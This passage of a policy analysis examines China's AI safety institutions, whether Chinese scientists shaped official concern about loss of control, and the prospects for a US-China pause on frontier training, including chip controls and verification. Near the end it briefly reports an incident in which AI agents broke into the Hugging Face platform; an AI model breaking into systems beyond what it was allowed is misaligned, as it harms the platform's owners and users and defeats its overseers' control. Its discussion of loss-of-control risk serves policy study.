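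The rule's main weakness is that each developer would apply it to itself. A company whose model lands in the red zone has a strong incentive to question the test, particularly when its rivals have not adopted the framework. Concordia AI, which runs a separate platform that monitors frontier risks, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, but it has no authority to act on such findings.

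### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The British and American governments have set up institutes to test frontier models. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Its Chinese name describes it more modestly as a research network and puts "development" before "safety".

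The Carnegie Endowment considers the association's launch an important sign of where the Chinese conversation about AI safety is going. The association's main job is to represent China abroad by giving foreign institutes somebody to talk to. Its members also do research and advise the government. No known law lets it inspect a laboratory, demand access to an unreleased model or forbid a training run.

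Like the Chinese association, Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to stop a developer, and it relies on companies to let it examine models before release. It could test Kimi K3 because Moonshot had made the model public. The main difference is that the institute is part of the government and employs its own testers, whereas the association depends on what its members choose to do. If researchers at a member organisation found that a model had entered the red zone, they could warn the developer or take the result to the CAC. The CAC could then refuse to list the model, but the developer could still go on training it.

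## Analysts' accounts: did the scientists influence policy?

Most specialists who have studied China's official concern about AI risk partly credit scientists for it, but none of the main accounts shows that a scientist persuaded an official to consider a halt. The evidence of influence is strongest where scientists or their organisations helped to write official texts. It is weaker for the top leadership's priorities, which ChatGPT, diplomacy and the Party's interest in political control could also explain. Analysts disagree even more about whether China would join a halt, partly because no government has formally proposed one to China.

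### Two accounts from the Carnegie Endowment

In his 2024 article, Sheehan argues that worry about extreme risks surfaced among leading Chinese scientists around 2020 and then gained some traction with senior policymakers. His evidence is the order in which papers, speeches and official documents appeared. In 2021, for example, Gao Wen co-wrote a paper on general AI that described a system that improves itself until it far surpasses people, and warned that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Because Gao advises the government, Sheehan took the paper as a sign that people with access to officials were thinking about the problem. The order of the papers, speeches and documents is consistent with scientists having influenced policy, but scientists and officials could also have reacted separately to the same events.

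*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) addresses a narrower question with better evidence. It examines how the China AI Safety and Development Association came about, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. It describes Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying as policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea until somebody in power adopts it, and calls the association's launch a significant victory for this group. Interviews can reveal contacts that never appear in print, but people who campaigned for an institution have a reason to believe the campaign worked. However, Singer and colleagues also write that the group holds a minority position in Chinese AI policy, and that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions.

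The China Media Project rejects some Western researchers' conclusion that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. It cites Sheehan when discussing this conclusion, and argues that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. Both sides could be partly right, since scientists may have got their words into official documents while officials understood those words differently.

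### Timing and shared wording

Four pairs of texts make up much of the case for influence.

| Earlier step by scientists or advisers | Later official statement | Interval | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021: the science ministry's expert committee says AI should always be under human control | October 2023: Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative contains nearly the same phrase | 25 months | ChatGPT had made human control a worldwide topic |
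| July 2024: Yao and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory urge a shift of research towards safety | July 2024: a Party decision calls for a system to oversee AI *anquan* | A few weeks | The Party spends months drafting such decisions |
| February 2025: the new association proposes early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks | April 2025: the Politburo calls for risk warning and emergency response | 2 months | Officials use similar systems for other disasters |
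| September 2025: TC260's framework adopts "preventing loss of control" as a principle | July 2026: Xi speaks of loss of control at the World AI Conference | 10 months | Chinese models had come close to the frontier |

The second pair is the weakest, because speeches made a few weeks before the decision probably came too late to affect it. The fourth is more interesting because Xi used the same Chinese word as the framework, *shikong*, when he said, in MIRI's translation, that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's forum on the speech that this was his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. Leaders had long called for "controllable" AI, but that could mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

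Arcesati still doubted that Xi shared the concerns of foreign safety researchers, who worry that a system may pursue goals its developers did not intend. The day before the speech, a Party journal had published an essay suggesting a wider meaning of human control that includes preserving human judgement as people come to rely on machines.

### Who had access to officials?

Xue chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms, and Zeng Yi, who later signed the pause letter, has also sat on it. The scientists' contact with government is well documented, because the committee advised a ministry and published the phrase itself. The claim that Xi's initiative took the phrase from the committee is an inference. Xi's drafters could have picked it up from foreign debates, but a committee inside their own government is a more likely source.

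Gao has had the most direct contact with the leadership. He lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018, about three years before the paper that warned of catastrophe, so the lecture is weak evidence that the leaders heard that warning from him. At the World AI Conference in 2024, he described general AI as a distant possibility. Faisal reports that he said in Hong Kong in December 2026 that China should not hinder development "simply because of one concern or another". A scientist with access to the leadership can therefore spread both concern about AI and opposition to a slowdown.

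The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary included the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues suggest that the association's members may have influenced this language, but they base this on timing and similar ideas and do not document a briefing.

The drafting of the safety framework is the best-documented route by which scientists may have influenced policy. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 name leading laboratories, universities and technical organisations close to the government, so experts from these bodies were credited with contributing to a text that discusses loss of control. But the acknowledgements also name Alibaba and Huawei, which have an interest in light regulation, and Sheehan and Singer do not identify who proposed the circuit breakers.

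State laboratories have passed ideas in both directions. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers published a report that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that governments should fund safety research and share the results widely. Xue, the lead drafter, joined the scientists in Venice two months later in signing a statement with almost the same title. An idea developed in China thus entered an international text, which weakens the view that Chinese scientists merely repeat Western concerns to their government.

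The founding of the association is the closest officials came to granting a request from the scientists. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly urged China to set up a safety institute in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, and the association was formed seven months later. Before it was formed, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had surveyed government-linked bodies that did similar work, including most of the association's eventual founding institutions. Several groups had competed to become the national institute, and with a network the government did not have to choose between them.

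The scientists had enough influence to get an association set up, but it was modest and could not test models. When Singer and colleagues studied it, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain had given its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 people. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls the association a loose network without a secretariat and suggests that the Chinese government had not yet decided on its approach.

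### Explanations that depend less on scientists

Sheehan himself gives ChatGPT part of the credit. Its release in late 2022 made AI safety much more prominent in China, and Yao spoke about the subject more often and more urgently the following year. Gao's paper and the ethical norms came before ChatGPT, but its release may explain why officials began to pay attention. It also encouraged them to promote AI. By July 2023 the government wanted economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns, and it softened its draft rules on generative AI before adopting them.

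Foreign governments provided examples to copy. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in November 2023, and Chinese experts began to campaign for an equivalent. Chinese companies made their own safety commitments seven months after the international commitments in Seoul. These foreign examples do not rule out influence by the scientists, because some of the people who took part in foreign meetings also promoted the ideas at home.

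China's diplomatic aims explain the association better than they explain the safety framework. China was not part of the international network of safety institutes when the network began, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a way for China to join international discussions. The association's website appeared only in English. By contrast, TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, a week before the UN General Assembly met. At the UN, China promoted a different initiative, about spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers.

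Political control is the most serious rival explanation. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that China promotes global AI governance centred on sovereignty and state control. This explanation fits China's binding rules, which mostly concern content, but it accounts less well for the framework's warning about terrorists using AI to learn about biological and chemical weapons.

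However, the Party's desire to control society also gives it a reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that a rogue system could threaten the Party's rule by causing chaos across the country. According to the paper, Beijing probably worries more about an American laboratory rushing out a model than about its own companies. If so, the scientists only had to convince the leaders that AI could endanger the Party's control, without changing what the leaders wanted.

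Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains the change in 2026 differently. She wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she argued, China has to address the world's concerns about AI if it wants to lead the field. Her account helps explain Xi's new emphasis, but TC260 was already writing about power-seeking AI in September 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention.

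The most plausible reading combines these explanations. Scientists supplied the wording and the experts, and leaders used both when they had their own reasons to. That would also explain why official texts include the scientists' language about control but not their support for stopping development, which conflicts with the leadership's economic aims.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards general AI. They wrote that most of the country's influential policy advisers thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate for it. The leadership had not made general AI a national target, and its plans were about using AI in the economy. They saw no sign of an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They concluded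 that the race was between American companies, which cited a Chinese threat when they lobbied against regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critique that makes the same argument and calls the race between the United States and China largely "a fiction".

Later work supports their account of official aims. In April 2026, Kyle I. Chan told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve general AI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). They warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears, in which each side would cut back on safety to stay ahead.

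The best counterargument is that Alibaba has said it aims to build superintelligence. A country can race through its companies even if its government has set no such goal, just as the American race is mostly between companies. Sheehan also found in 2024 that Chinese leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about safety. A government with that worry will push its developers to match each new American model, whether or not it believes in superintelligence.

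Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, China might still reject a pause. A government that wants better models for factories and hospitals would have good reason to oppose a general halt to frontier training. It would lose much less from a prohibition on superintelligence, which it is not trying to build. Their argument therefore gives more reason to think the 2025 statement's prohibition is feasible than the 2023 letter's pause.

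### Would China stop if the United States did?

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Some analysts agree that China won't pause, at least on American terms. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia says in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He thinks Beijing regards AI as central to its sovereignty. Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), expect China to refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

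These are predictions about unequal offers, and China might respond differently to an equal one. Alvin Wang Graylin, who signed the extinction-risk statement, rejects Bessent's view. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the belief that China would keep going if the United States slowed down "complete BS". Nobody has tested either prediction, but reporters have sometimes treated the question as settled. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) states that both leaders had rejected the idea, but for China it cites the Foreign Ministry's remark about fearmongering, which was not a refusal.

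Around the beginning of September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published the closest thing to a list of Chinese terms, though its post does not commit the government. According to the Center for American Progress, many observers read the post as a signal of China's conditions for the coming talks. The first was to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was for the United States to prove that any rules would be equally effective against its own companies, including through third-party audits. The think tank also cites a Chinese proposal to jointly test, and possibly regulate, capabilities that could cause serious harm. The proposal is closer to a red line than to a pause.

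The think tank considers the second condition mostly met. This is generous, because the US government kept its framework for testing new models secret, and the Illinois audit requirement that the think tank cites as an example does not take effect until 2028. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably say that Washington had not yet shown what its rules were.

The think tank also proposed five results for the September talks. The two governments agreed to one, an emergency channel, and partly to another, regular meetings. They did not define a security threat that would justify slowing down. The talks show that the two countries can agree on AI, but provide little evidence about whether they would agree to a halt, which the White House did not want either.

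Companies' behaviour is better evidence than their statements, and Chinese companies have a poor record of keeping safety commitments. AI Frontiers' 2025 article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it described compliance elsewhere as patchy too. DeepSeek also dropped out of a second round of Chinese commitments that summer. Companies that do not keep voluntary promises would probably not observe a voluntary pause, so a Chinese halt would need an order from the state.

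### How chip controls make a pause look like containment

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, so the American lead in chips could grow during a pause. Suppose an American developer has 100,000 advanced chips and buys another 100,000 a year, while a Chinese developer has 20,000 and can get only 10,000 a year. Both stop training large models for one year but continue to buy chips. The American developer would go from having five times as many chips to nearly seven times as many, although both obeyed the same rule. The Chinese developer would have good reason to think the pause had worked against it.

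The history of the controls adds to this suspicion. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the Biden administration reportedly introduced them partly to secure a lead in general AI. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that American efforts to slow Chinese companies undermine progress towards a global safety framework. If the US government also proposed a slowdown, Chinese officials would have some reason to see it and the efforts to slow China as one policy.

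Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. Officials remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, and they fear a deal that would lock the country into second place.

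The Cold War is not a reassuring precedent either. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) recounts an exchange in which the columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Washington has not consistently treated the controls as a safety measure. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By December it had approved sales of a more capable Nvidia chip, the H200. A payment to the Treasury does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell. The deal suggests that the controls also serve commercial and strategic aims, and it shows that Washington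 is willing to bargain over them.

Relaxing the controls could make a pause fairer, but it would not stop China from building its own chip industry. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China's policy of building a domestic industry began long before the American restrictions, and that Beijing had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei chips even when they could buy foreign ones.

Some supporters of an agreement think China's chip shortage gives it a reason to accept one, since a halt would also restrain the better-equipped United States. This incentive is probably shrinking. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that the limits on computing power were real but that Chinese industry was adapting to them. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington cannot hold China back indefinitely and should therefore cooperate.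 If that is right, the United States would give up less by agreeing to a halt than it might think, because its lead will shrink anyway.

Goldstein and Salib conclude instead that Washington should threaten to throttle China's progress to obtain a mutual agreement on pacing. The threat might give China more reason to agree, but it would also confirm the suspicion that Americans want a slowdown to contain China. It could work only if China believed the threat would end once it signed.

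### What verification would have to show each side

The two governments would need different evidence that a halt was real. American officials would want to know that no Chinese laboratory was secretly training a large model on Huawei chips or in a rented data centre abroad. They would also want proof that state laboratories had stopped along with the companies.

Chinese officials would want evidence about unreleased American models, because companies often use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. They would also need to know that the halt covered American government projects. Inspections would have to reveal little else, since some people in China already suspect that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets.

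Neither government is ready to produce or judge such evidence. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, several American agencies have relevant expertise, but none is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China. China has a similar problem, with responsibility spread across regulators, economic ministries, security services and the army. An agreement would therefore have to settle which agency on each side could order a developer to stop, and which could certify that the developer had stopped.

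Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests starting with evidence of the danger. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that Americans could influence China by honestly showing "what we're observing and what we're doing about it". Her main example was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A technical briefing on the attack would require no inspections and could help both governments decide what counts as a security threat.

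Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel," which he describes as modest and pragmatic. If each country improved safety at home, neither would have to trust the other's inspectors. This is easier to arrange than a joint halt but cannot replace one, because a government that stops its own developers will still want to know whether the other side has stopped.
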